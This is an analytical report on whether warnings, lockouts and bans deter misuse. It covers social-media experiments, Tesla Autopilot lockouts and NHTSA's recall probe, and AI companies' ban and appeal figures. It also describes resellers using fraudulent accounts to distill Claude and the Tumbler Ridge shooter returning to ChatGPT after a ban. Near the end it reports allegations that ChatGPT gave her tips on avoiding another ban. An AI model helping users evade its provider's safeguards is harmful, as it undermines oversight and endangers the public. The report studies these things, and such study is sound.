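In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether the threat of suspension would reduce hate speech on Twitter. In the summer of 2020, they identified thousands of new accounts that had used hateful language and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then found 4,327 followers of the suspended accounts who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets.

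The researchers randomly assigned these people to receive one of six warnings or none. Each warning was a public tweet telling the person that an account they followed had been suspended and that the same could happen to them. Some versions emphasized what the person would lose if suspended, and others were meant to sound credible or legitimate.

A warning reduced the share of hateful tweets over the next week by 0.7 percentage points, or about 10%. For someone posting eight tweets a day, the sample average, that is a drop from about 3.9 hateful tweets a week to 3.5. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021) reports a drop of 15% to 20% for the more politely phrased warnings, which acknowledged the person's right to express themselves. The evidence that politeness helps is only suggestive, because the differences between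 the six versions were too small for strong conclusions. The effect of the warnings had faded a month later.

The Twitter experiment by Yildirim and colleagues is good evidence that a threat alone can change behaviour, at least briefly. The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers, and they expect that an official warning from Twitter would have a larger effect. That seems likely, because the researchers could not suspend anybody.

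An AI company's warning would have that authority, but ChatGPT users rarely know who else has been banned, whereas Twitter users can see that an account they follow has disappeared. The Twitter warnings were also public, so some people may have toned down their language because others were watching. A private email to a chatbot user would not create that pressure.

The researchers used a list of words to identify hateful tweets, so someone who switched to a slur not on the list would have appeared to improve.

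### Users on either side of a threshold

The Facebook study avoids the ethical problem by using cutoffs that the company had already set. Software scored comments for violence and incitement, with one cutoff for deleting them and a lower one for hiding them. Comments just above and just below a cutoff were very similar, so it was close to chance which of them Facebook acted against. The researchers analysed 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults over three months in 2022.

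In the first week after a deletion, people broke fewer rules but also commented less. Over a follow-up of up to four weeks, they went back to commenting about as much as before but still broke fewer rules, so commenting less cannot fully explain the drop. Some may have learned to stay just below the threshold for deletion.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what its author did next. Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments, but people whose comments were hidden might not have noticed. This fits the view that hidden throttling cannot deter people, but doesn't prove it, because hidden comments had lower scores and the people who wrote them may have differed from those whose comments were deleted.

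The researchers looked separately at people who had already broken the rules once recently. Facebook deleted the offending comment and suspended them from posting for a day. This comes closer to withdrawing a service, but the suspension's effect can't be isolated because everyone suspended also had a comment deleted. Comparing them with first-time offenders wouldn't isolate it either, because repeat offenders may respond differently to any penalty.

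AI companies could use the same method where their classifiers trigger action above a set score. But the results would apply only to borderline cases. Someone whose request barely counts as a violation may have made an honest mistake and be easy to correct, unlike someone who has spent weeks looking for a way around the filter.

Some of the benefit would not carry over to chatbots. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also reduced rule-breaking by other people, but a conversation with a chatbot usually has no other people in it. Deletion also takes away a commenter's audience, which may have been their only reason for commenting, while someone who wants malware from a chatbot can try again with a different prompt.

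### Choosing among penalties

Meta has also tested how to choose a penalty. *Predictive Response Optimization* describes a system for dealing with scraping, in which automated programs collect data from Instagram and Facebook. For each suspicious account, the system predicts how much abuse would follow each possible response and how much trouble that response would cause legitimate users. It then chooses the responses that minimise total abuse while keeping that trouble within a set limit. It can do nothing, ban the account or take a milder step, such as showing a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for programs).

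An invented example shows why milder responses help. Suppose half of 1,000 suspicious accounts are bots, and the company is willing to lose 50 innocent users. It can ban only 100 accounts, which stops about 50 bots. If a CAPTCHA stops 80% of bots and drives away 5% of people, showing one to all 1,000 accounts would stop 400 bots and lose 25 innocent users with the same detector.

In experiments on the two networks, Meta compared the new system with its existing rules. Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measurable harm to legitimate use. Meta attributes the difference to how well developed the old and new systems were on each network. How much a company can gain by choosing penalties better therefore depends heavily on how well it was choosing them before.

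Meta also found signs that it had been too strict with people using its mobile website. When it changed the system to account for users who left, the number leaving fell by 68%. A company that counted only the abuse it stopped would have missed this problem.

Of the platform studies, this one applies best to API abuse, where much of the misuse is also automated and a provider can slow an account down, ask for identification or close it. But it provides little evidence about deterrence, because the threat of a ban doesn't change how a scraping program behaves, although its operator may change tactics. When scrapers began to evade one of Meta's responses, the system started using that response less often, whereas a fixed series of strikes would have kept applying it.

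## What lockouts did on the road

Researchers have observed a few lockouts in ordinary traffic, but without the controls needed to isolate their effect. Mueller and colleagues, from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed 14 new Tesla drivers for a month. Lockouts became rarer, but the drivers also took their hands off the wheel more. The US road safety regulator has crash reports from far more cars, and since 2024 it has been investigating whether a recall that introduced suspensions from using Autopilot was adequate.

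### Fourteen new drivers

MIT lent each volunteer a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to use as their own car. Twelve of the 14 were men, their ages ranged from 25 to 58, and none had used partial automation before. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras filmed the driver, the central screen and the road ahead, and the car's data showed when Autopilot was on. (Autopilot is Tesla's name for Autosteer and adaptive cruise control working together.)

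The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only through a steering wheel sensor that detected turning force, not touch.

The alerts came in stages. The first was silent and could last about 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres. The screen showed a small grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. Then the icon turned red and the car beeped once, then twice. Finally, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

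The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any, but recorded 16. One driver had 12, another had two, and two had one each. The other ten had none.

| Week | Alerts that stayed silent | Per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts | Per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
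|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, the estimated rate of escalated alerts per mile, including lockouts, had fallen by 64%, while the rate of silent alerts had risen by 26%. Both estimates account for differences between drivers. The fall is less certain than the rise because it is based on so few events, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

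These drivers faced only the trip lockout, because Tesla did not add suspensions to ordinary Autopilot until the recall. Under Tesla's current strike rule, the driver with 12 lockouts would have been suspended. The other three drivers had only four lockouts between them, and none would have come close to a suspension. At least nine of the 13 lockouts in the first two weeks therefore belonged to the driver with 12, enough to reach five strikes even with one expiring after every 3.5 clean days.

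### How drivers learned the timing

Drivers learned how long they could ignore an alert before it became unpleasant. They let 38 alerts reach the audible stages in the first week, but only nine in the fourth. They usually nudged the wheel, as the message told them to, and then went back to what they had been doing. By week four, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended than in week one.

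The researchers coded what drivers did from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around the silent alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on things unrelated to driving, such as phones, food and conversation.

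Part of the rise in hands-off time could come from a change in the mix of alerts. Many early alerts went to drivers who were holding the wheel but not turning it enough. If drivers learned to avoid those alerts, a larger share of the rest would involve drivers who had let go, even if nobody had become less careful.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week one and 43% in week four. Multiplying the rates in the table by these shares gives a fall from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles in alerts that began with a hand on the wheel, and a rise from about 50 to 190 in those that began with both hands off. The calculation is rough, but a more than threefold increase is hard to attribute to a change in the mix.

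Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond more quickly, and silent alerts as a whole did become about 0.4 seconds shorter. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put one back in the fourth week (2.8 seconds) as in the first. There was a clearer change in how soon they let go again.

Whether this made driving safer depends on how the danger of a lapse grows with its length. Multiplying the number of alerts by their average duration gives about 62 minutes of alerts in the first week and 60 in the fourth, but the time in escalated alerts fell from about 12 minutes to two. Drivers had replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) notes that longer lapses carry a higher risk of a crash, but that short ones could become so frequent that the moments of attention between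 them are of little value.

The alerts themselves distracted drivers from the road, because many looked at the central screen, where the alerts appeared. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent alert but only 56% of the time during it. They looked back at the road afterwards, but in a car that produces an alert every three miles, these glances at the screen are frequent.

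### Whether the lockouts deterred anyone

Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout "effective deterrents of excessive system misuse", both in the moment and in the longer term. Lockouts fell from nine a week to one, and not because drivers used Autopilot less. Silent alerts rose by 39% in number but only 26% per mile, which implies that the group drove about 10% more miles on Autopilot in the last week than in the first.

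The main difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. To measure the effect of lockouts, the researchers would have needed similar drivers whose cars gave the same alerts but never locked them out. Those drivers would also have been getting used to a new car, a new screen and a sensor that does not register a resting hand. They too might have learned within a week or two to respond before the beeping started, because beeping is annoying.

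One driver also accounts for much of the result. That person had between nine and 12 lockouts in the first two weeks and at most three in the last two. If the split was nine and three, it is weak evidence of a change, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. If it was 12 and none, the driver improved dramatically, but that is still only one person. A business trip in the first week could have had the same effect on the total.

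About a quarter of escalated alerts ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks (nine of 38, four of 17 and two of eight). In the fourth week one of nine did, which is too few alerts to distinguish from a quarter. If drivers had come to fear the lockout, this share should have fallen, because they would have been more likely to stop the sequence before the end. Lockouts became rarer mainly because fewer alerts escalated. Deterrence could still explain that, since drivers anxious to avoid a lockout might also start answering the silent alerts sooner, but a dislike of the noise would produce the same pattern.

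The steering sensor also makes the lockouts harder to interpret. Annotators could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of these at least one hand was on the wheel when the first alert began. The same was true of 52% of the silent alerts. Some of these drivers may have thought they were doing what the car required, although a person can hold the wheel while staring at a phone, and anybody who missed a flashing light and several tones was probably not giving the road full attention. The lockout would have taught drivers who thought they were complying to push harder on the wheel, so fewer lockouts afterwards would not mean that they were paying more attention to the road.

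Genuine distraction seems to have played a part. The more time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving, the more likely an alert was to escalate. Drivers spent about 49% of their time on such activities before an escalated alert and 47% in the ten seconds after it, so even alerts that reached the audible stages did little to make them stop.

The evidence that lockouts prevent further use is better. In five of the 16 trips, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on, twice within two seconds of losing it. Slowing the car had not persuaded these drivers to stop using Autopilot, and they would have kept using it if they had not been locked out. Some may not have understood the message on the screen. The researchers did not analyse the rest of each trip, so it is unknown whether drivers who lost Autopilot put their phones away or kept using them while steering by hand.

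Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could start their alerts earlier, escalate faster and take account of how often a driver has needed reminding on the same trip. The last idea would help with the habit their drivers developed of answering alerts at the silent stage, because answering each one promptly would no longer be enough. The UN's 01 series now does something similar, but it counts only escalated requests, so it would miss drivers with this habit unless the manufacturer also set a strict limit on ordinary requests.

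### The Volvo comparison

There is no record of how the Tesla drivers behaved when they steered for themselves, so it is hard to know what behavior they returned to after a lockout. The IIHS and MIT's AgeLab did record this for other drivers in a separate study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, led by Ian Reagan. They lent 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and compared how often the volunteers did things besides driving while on highways, with the system on and with it off.

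Drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle electronics with Pilot Assist on, whether they used it a lot or hardly at all. Because Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The first group drove with the original software and the second with improved lane centering. Both were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group also had updated attention reminders, and was no more distracted at the end than at the beginning. But its distraction was already high at the start, and its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system.

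Reagan wouldn't credit the new reminders with stopping the increase. The groups also differed in their driving, because the researchers had by then begun to recruit only people who did a lot of highway driving. Such people may settle into their habits sooner.

The same drivers were less distracted without assistance than with it. If a driver who loses Autopilot behaves like an ordinary driver steering by hand, a lockout should reduce distraction for the rest of the trip. However, drivers chose when to use Pilot Assist. Some may have switched it on because they already wanted to do something else, such as eat, and a lockout would not remove that desire.

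### What the crash investigators found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began looking at Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to a fuller investigation called EA22002. Before closing the case in April 2024, its staff reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because, for example, there was too little data, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not on.

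NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident when moving the wheel, and the car left the road. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

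Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 82% of the 135 crashes where the data showed the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, for instance, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid the crash.

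Lockouts would have prevented few of these crashes. In the MIT cars, the average durations of the stages in an escalated sequence, from the first silent alert to the end of a lockout event, added up to about 25 seconds. Five seconds of inattention could be enough for a crash, so a driver could hit a stopped fire engine long before being locked out.

NHTSA notes that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for engagement but were still not watching the road. Other drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring. Lockouts apply only to drivers the system detects as inattentive, so longer lockouts would not affect either group.

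NHTSA blamed the design as much as the drivers. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that allowed them to do a great deal. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. This difference gave Tesla drivers a small incentive not to move the wheel, even though the car measured their attention by whether they moved it.

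These crash counts cannot provide a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives automatic crash reports mainly when airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data had missed. Other carmakers rely mostly on customers to report crashes, so comparing totals between companies would also be misleading.

### The recall

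On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had built with Autosteer for the US market. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that in some circumstances its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said that it disagreed with the regulator's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the remedy, a software update, into five parts. One was the one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly lost Autopilot. Tesla also made the alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. The fifth part let drivers choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With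 that setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also lose cruise control and would notice the car slowing.

Most cars got the update quickly because Tesla sent it over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1.82 million cars, or 90%, as updated in the first quarterly report and 2.01 million, or 99%, by the end of 2025. Almost every driver got all five parts of the update within a few months, so researchers had few drivers without it to compare them with. If crashes had halved, nobody could tell from the total whether the suspensions or the larger lettering was responsible.

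### The query into the recall

NHTSA was not satisfied with the recall remedy, and on 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, it opened a follow-up investigation, RQ24009. The agency's reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of its own tests.

There were 20 such crashes, with no injuries listed. The table compares them with the 467 from the earlier investigation.

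| Type of crash | Before the recall | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Accidental steering override | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix is almost identical. If the update had mainly made drivers watch the road, the first type's share should have fallen. With only 20 crashes, though, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, so a considerable improvement is still possible.

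NHTSA counted fewer crashes a month in these categories after the recall, but this is weak evidence that the recall helped. It counted 216 in roughly the last 13 months of its earlier review, or about 17 a month, and 20 in the first four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. The second count was preliminary, many cars spent part of that period without the update, and Tesla had separately released software to reduce crashes on wet roads. The counts also don't adjust for how far people drove on Autopilot.

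NHTSA's tests were less favourable to Tesla. In cars whose cabin camera could not see the driver, its engineers found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. For those drivers, the same lapse would have set off the same sequence of warnings as before, with a suspension added at the end for repeat offenders. The agency was also concerned that drivers could undo part of the remedy. Tesla had left the single-pull setting off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

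Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of automated driving, took the agency's letter as proof that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that he saw the recall as an attempt to pacify the regulator. The letter supports his first criticism about the warnings but contains no evidence either way about the suspensions.

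NHTSA asked Tesla for that evidence. It requested the number of strikes, strikeouts and suspensions each week, by model, and their dates for each car. It also requested the miles driven with Autopilot on and off, and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings from January 2021 onwards. For every crash after the recall, it wanted the driver's strike record at the time and the interval between the last warning and the collision. NHTSA also asked how Tesla had chosen a one-week suspension and whether Tesla had calculated how many crashes this would prevent.

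An analyst could use these figures to check whether a driver's warnings per mile fall after a suspension, and whether they rise again as the strikes expire. The analyst could also check whether drivers who crashed already had strikes. If most had none, suspensions are aimed at the wrong people.

Tesla's numbers are not public. Tesla sent its first answers to NHTSA on 1 July 2024 and asked the agency to treat them as confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the request covered the whole response, so there is no public version. In August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week to answer a question about its use of human-factors science, including whether any jobs in that field had since been eliminated. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) granted a further partial extension a few days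 later.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list, shows RQ24009 as still open. If the list is up to date, the regulator has not yet ruled on whether the recall worked.

Crash reports since then have not filled the gap. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In April 2025, a 2024 Model Y ran off Interstate 35 in Missouri and hit a guardrail, killing its 64-year-old driver. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told the regulator that the system was engaged and the car was travelling at 73 mph. Tesla had blacked out the description of what happened, so an outsider cannot tell whether the driver ignored several warnings or was watching the road and received none.

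### Musk's claim about texting

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued against strict monitoring, saying that drivers were switching to manual driving to read their texts "so the computer doesn't yell at them". If so, Tesla's alerts and strikes were shifting phone use to manual driving, when the car was least able to help.

Musk has an obvious interest in the claim, because Tesla sells Full Self-Driving, customers dislike being nagged, and the claim gives Tesla a safety argument for nagging them less. Tesla is also unusually well placed to check it, because its cars record when a driver switches the system off and most newer ones have a camera pointing at the driver. It could publish how often people pick up a phone in the half-minute after switching to manual, compared with other times.

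The claim is plausible because the 14 drivers in the MIT study changed their habits within weeks to avoid unpleasant alerts, and switching to manual before picking up a phone would be another way to avoid them.

Independent data give little direct support to the claim that drivers turn assistance off to text. The IIHS found more distraction with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than off, the opposite of what we would expect if most phone use had moved to manual driving. But Volvo's system in those years checked for hands on the wheel and did not have Tesla's strikes, so its drivers had less reason to switch it off. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers did forbidden things more often, and for longer, with assistance on because they thought it was safer. That too describes what people do when they expect to go unpunished. Neither study measured how often drivers turned the system off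 to text.

The MIT recordings could help answer the question, since they include both video of the driver and the state of Autopilot. But the researchers analysed only the moments around alerts, and a driver who switches Autopilot off before picking up the phone never triggers one. Federal crash reports would include some of these cases, because they cover crashes that happen within 30 seconds of Autopilot being in use. If a driver switched to manual and crashed after a minute of writing a reply, the crash would fall outside that limit and look like any other.

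Even if Musk is right that some drivers do this, the monitoring may still do more good than harm. As in the earlier formula, that depends on what share of phone use moves to manual driving and how much more dangerous it is there. Musk's remark includes neither number.

The claim also points to a remedy other than leniency. Drivers can escape the alerts by switching to manual only because the car then stops monitoring them. If the car also warned distracted drivers who were steering for themselves, as EU rules on distraction warnings require, drivers would gain much less by switching. Tesla could do this even though it could not easily suspend anyone from manual driving.

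Tesla instead loosened its monitoring. In December 2025 Musk said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Most US states ban texting at the wheel, and Tesla still tells drivers in its current manual not to hold anything during hands-free operation. Drivers could therefore get different ideas of what earns a strikeout from Musk and from the manual.

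Looser monitoring might lead some drivers to use their phones with driver assistance on rather than while driving manually, when the car gives them less help. It might also encourage people who had never texted at the wheel to start. Tesla's count of strikeouts could not show which effect was larger, because if the car stops flagging phone use in light traffic, recorded violations will fall on the day of the update even if every driver behaves exactly as before.

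## What companies' enforcement records show

Tesla's strike records are confidential, but Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. OpenAI publishes fewer totals and more detail about particular groups it has banned. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many banned people come back.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table compares this with the three previous half-years. The figures for the second half of 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and those for the first half of 2025 come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). Those for the second half of 2025 are Anthropic's figures as reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign website.

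| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

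Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods and appeals rose about as fast, but reversals rose 25-fold. If Anthropic had granted appeals at the same rate as in the previous period, it would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000.

Anthropic does not explain the jump. It may have made more mistakes while banning so many more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The mix of bans may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic said these bans were for violating its usage policy. Its 2026 description adds violations of the terms of service and of the rules on where Claude is available. Users can probably prove that they are in a supported country more easily than they can prove that they didn't write malware.

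### Why these are not error rates

Anthropic reversed about one ban in 270, but that doesn't show how many bans were wrong, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in early 2026. Some wrongly banned people may not have known that they could appeal, and others may have given up or opened another account. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, and half of all wrongly banned people appealed and won, Anthropic made 84,000 wrongful bans in six months. If only one in 20 appealed and won, it made 840,000, or about 7% of all bans.

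The rate per appeal is no better a guide. People who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, so mistaken bans are probably more common among appealed bans than among all bans. But fraudsters can appeal too, and reviewers can reject valid appeals.

Many banned accounts also have no individual customer behind them, because one operator can run thousands. Anthropic does not publish how many of the 11.4 million accounts it banned belonged to individuals. If, for example, 90% belonged to automated or fraudulent networks and Anthropic wrongly banned 210,000 individuals, those mistakes would make up less than 2% of all bans but 18% of the bans on individuals.

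Anthropic could measure its error rate by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 4%, or 230,000 to 460,000 wrongful bans in half a year.

Filings under the EU's Digital Services Act do not fill the gap. OpenAI says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. It also counts two actions when it removes a piece of content and closes the account. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025.

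In its filing for 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff usually decide whether a user has committed a violation that can lead to a ban, and that a person reviews each appeal. It gave no error rate for these decisions. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation for the first half of 2026, but gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals.

The European Commission says online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Act. Anthropic's 10.6% is much lower, but this doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes, because the European figure includes decisions about single posts, which are a different kind of judgement from banning an account.

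### What banned groups do next

The companies' threat reports, which describe groups they have caught misusing their models, are the best public evidence of what happens after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Some of these groups returned, some moved to another provider, and some continued without the model.

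Banning accounts linked to "Stop News", a Russian influence operation, did not stop it from using ChatGPT. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and a year later reported banning another set of accounts that worked for it. By then, the operators were making far fewer images with ChatGPT and were using it to write video scripts, as well as prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools. The earlier ban may have led to this change.

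In 2024, OpenAI banned another group, which it called "A2Z", and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same actor. The group appears to have moved to Claude after the ban, although it may have been using both companies' models all along. In a third case, OpenAI banned accounts that were writing posts for a network on X, and a news site in the Philippines later found part of the network still posting.

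Groups can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no provider can monitor or ban them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports the user uploaded described running Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen for similar operations.

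Losing ChatGPT's help did not prevent this campaign, and it is hard to tell whether the loss weakened the campaign. The posts that OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, but the same was true of many posts that other groups had written with ChatGPT. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developers in its 2025 report any ability they could not have got elsewhere. If that is right, they lost little by being banned.

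If OpenAI had banned the user at the first refusal, it would never have seen the status report that showed the campaign had gone ahead. The report also led investigators to hashtags and fake accounts on other platforms.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups in China that preferred ChatGPT to the open-weight models available to them, even though OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI could not determine why. An X account connected with one group had shared images that also appeared in a network that a Philippine news site found, but OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection. Investigators therefore can't always tell a returning group from a new one.

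These records don't show how often banned users return. The 2025 report labels only one of its seven case studies, Stop News, as a repeat offender, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI might also mistake a returning group for a new one, or not notice it at all.

### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

The largest published case of misuse through replacement accounts involves companies copying a model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

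Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, partly from technical data about the requests. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI had separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions.

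Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access. These services run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

At this scale, closing individual accounts achieves little. The campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account. If a replacement account cost $5 (an invented figure), a ban after 700 exchanges would add less than a cent per exchange. A company trying to copy a model worth billions of dollars can easily afford that.

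Such networks also inflate the ban count. If Anthropic closed all 20,000 accounts in one network, it would record 20,000 bans against a single reseller, who might return the next day.

In response, Anthropic relies less on individual bans and now looks for coordinated activity across many accounts, shares technical evidence with other companies and checks identity more strictly in the programmes that fraudsters exploited most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a competing model, which would be a form of throttling.

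### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, as Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI banned the suspect in a Canadian mass shooting from ChatGPT about eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that software scanning for misuse, including possible furthering of violence, had detected her account in June 2025.

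The company said her activity had not appeared to meet its threshold for a referral, an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others. According to Seek Your Sounds, a Canadian radio website, the company was also wary of reporting too many people because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

People suing OpenAI allege that about a dozen employees saw signs of an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police, but that the company's leaders refused, according to Courthouse News. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a later allegation that the public relations team overruled the investigators. No court has tested these claims.

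After the ban, the shooter opened a second account. OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from doing this, but says it learned of the account only after the attack. The plaintiffs allege that she used the second account to continue planning scenarios involving gun violence. Futurism remarked that OpenAI kept calling the closure of the first account a "ban" even though she had soon returned.

ChatGPT itself may have helped the Tumbler Ridge shooter keep using it. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* published details of some of her conversations with the chatbot. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that it reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about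 OpenAI*).

### Changes and lawsuits

OpenAI met British Columbia officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged earlier. The province says the company did not mention the account then and asked for a police contact the next day.

Two weeks after that, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, promising to improve its detection of people trying to evade its safeguards, prioritise finding the most dangerous offenders, strengthen its rules on contacting the police, and set up a direct line to Canadian law enforcement (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI also wrote that if it discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police (Michigan Public,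 2026).

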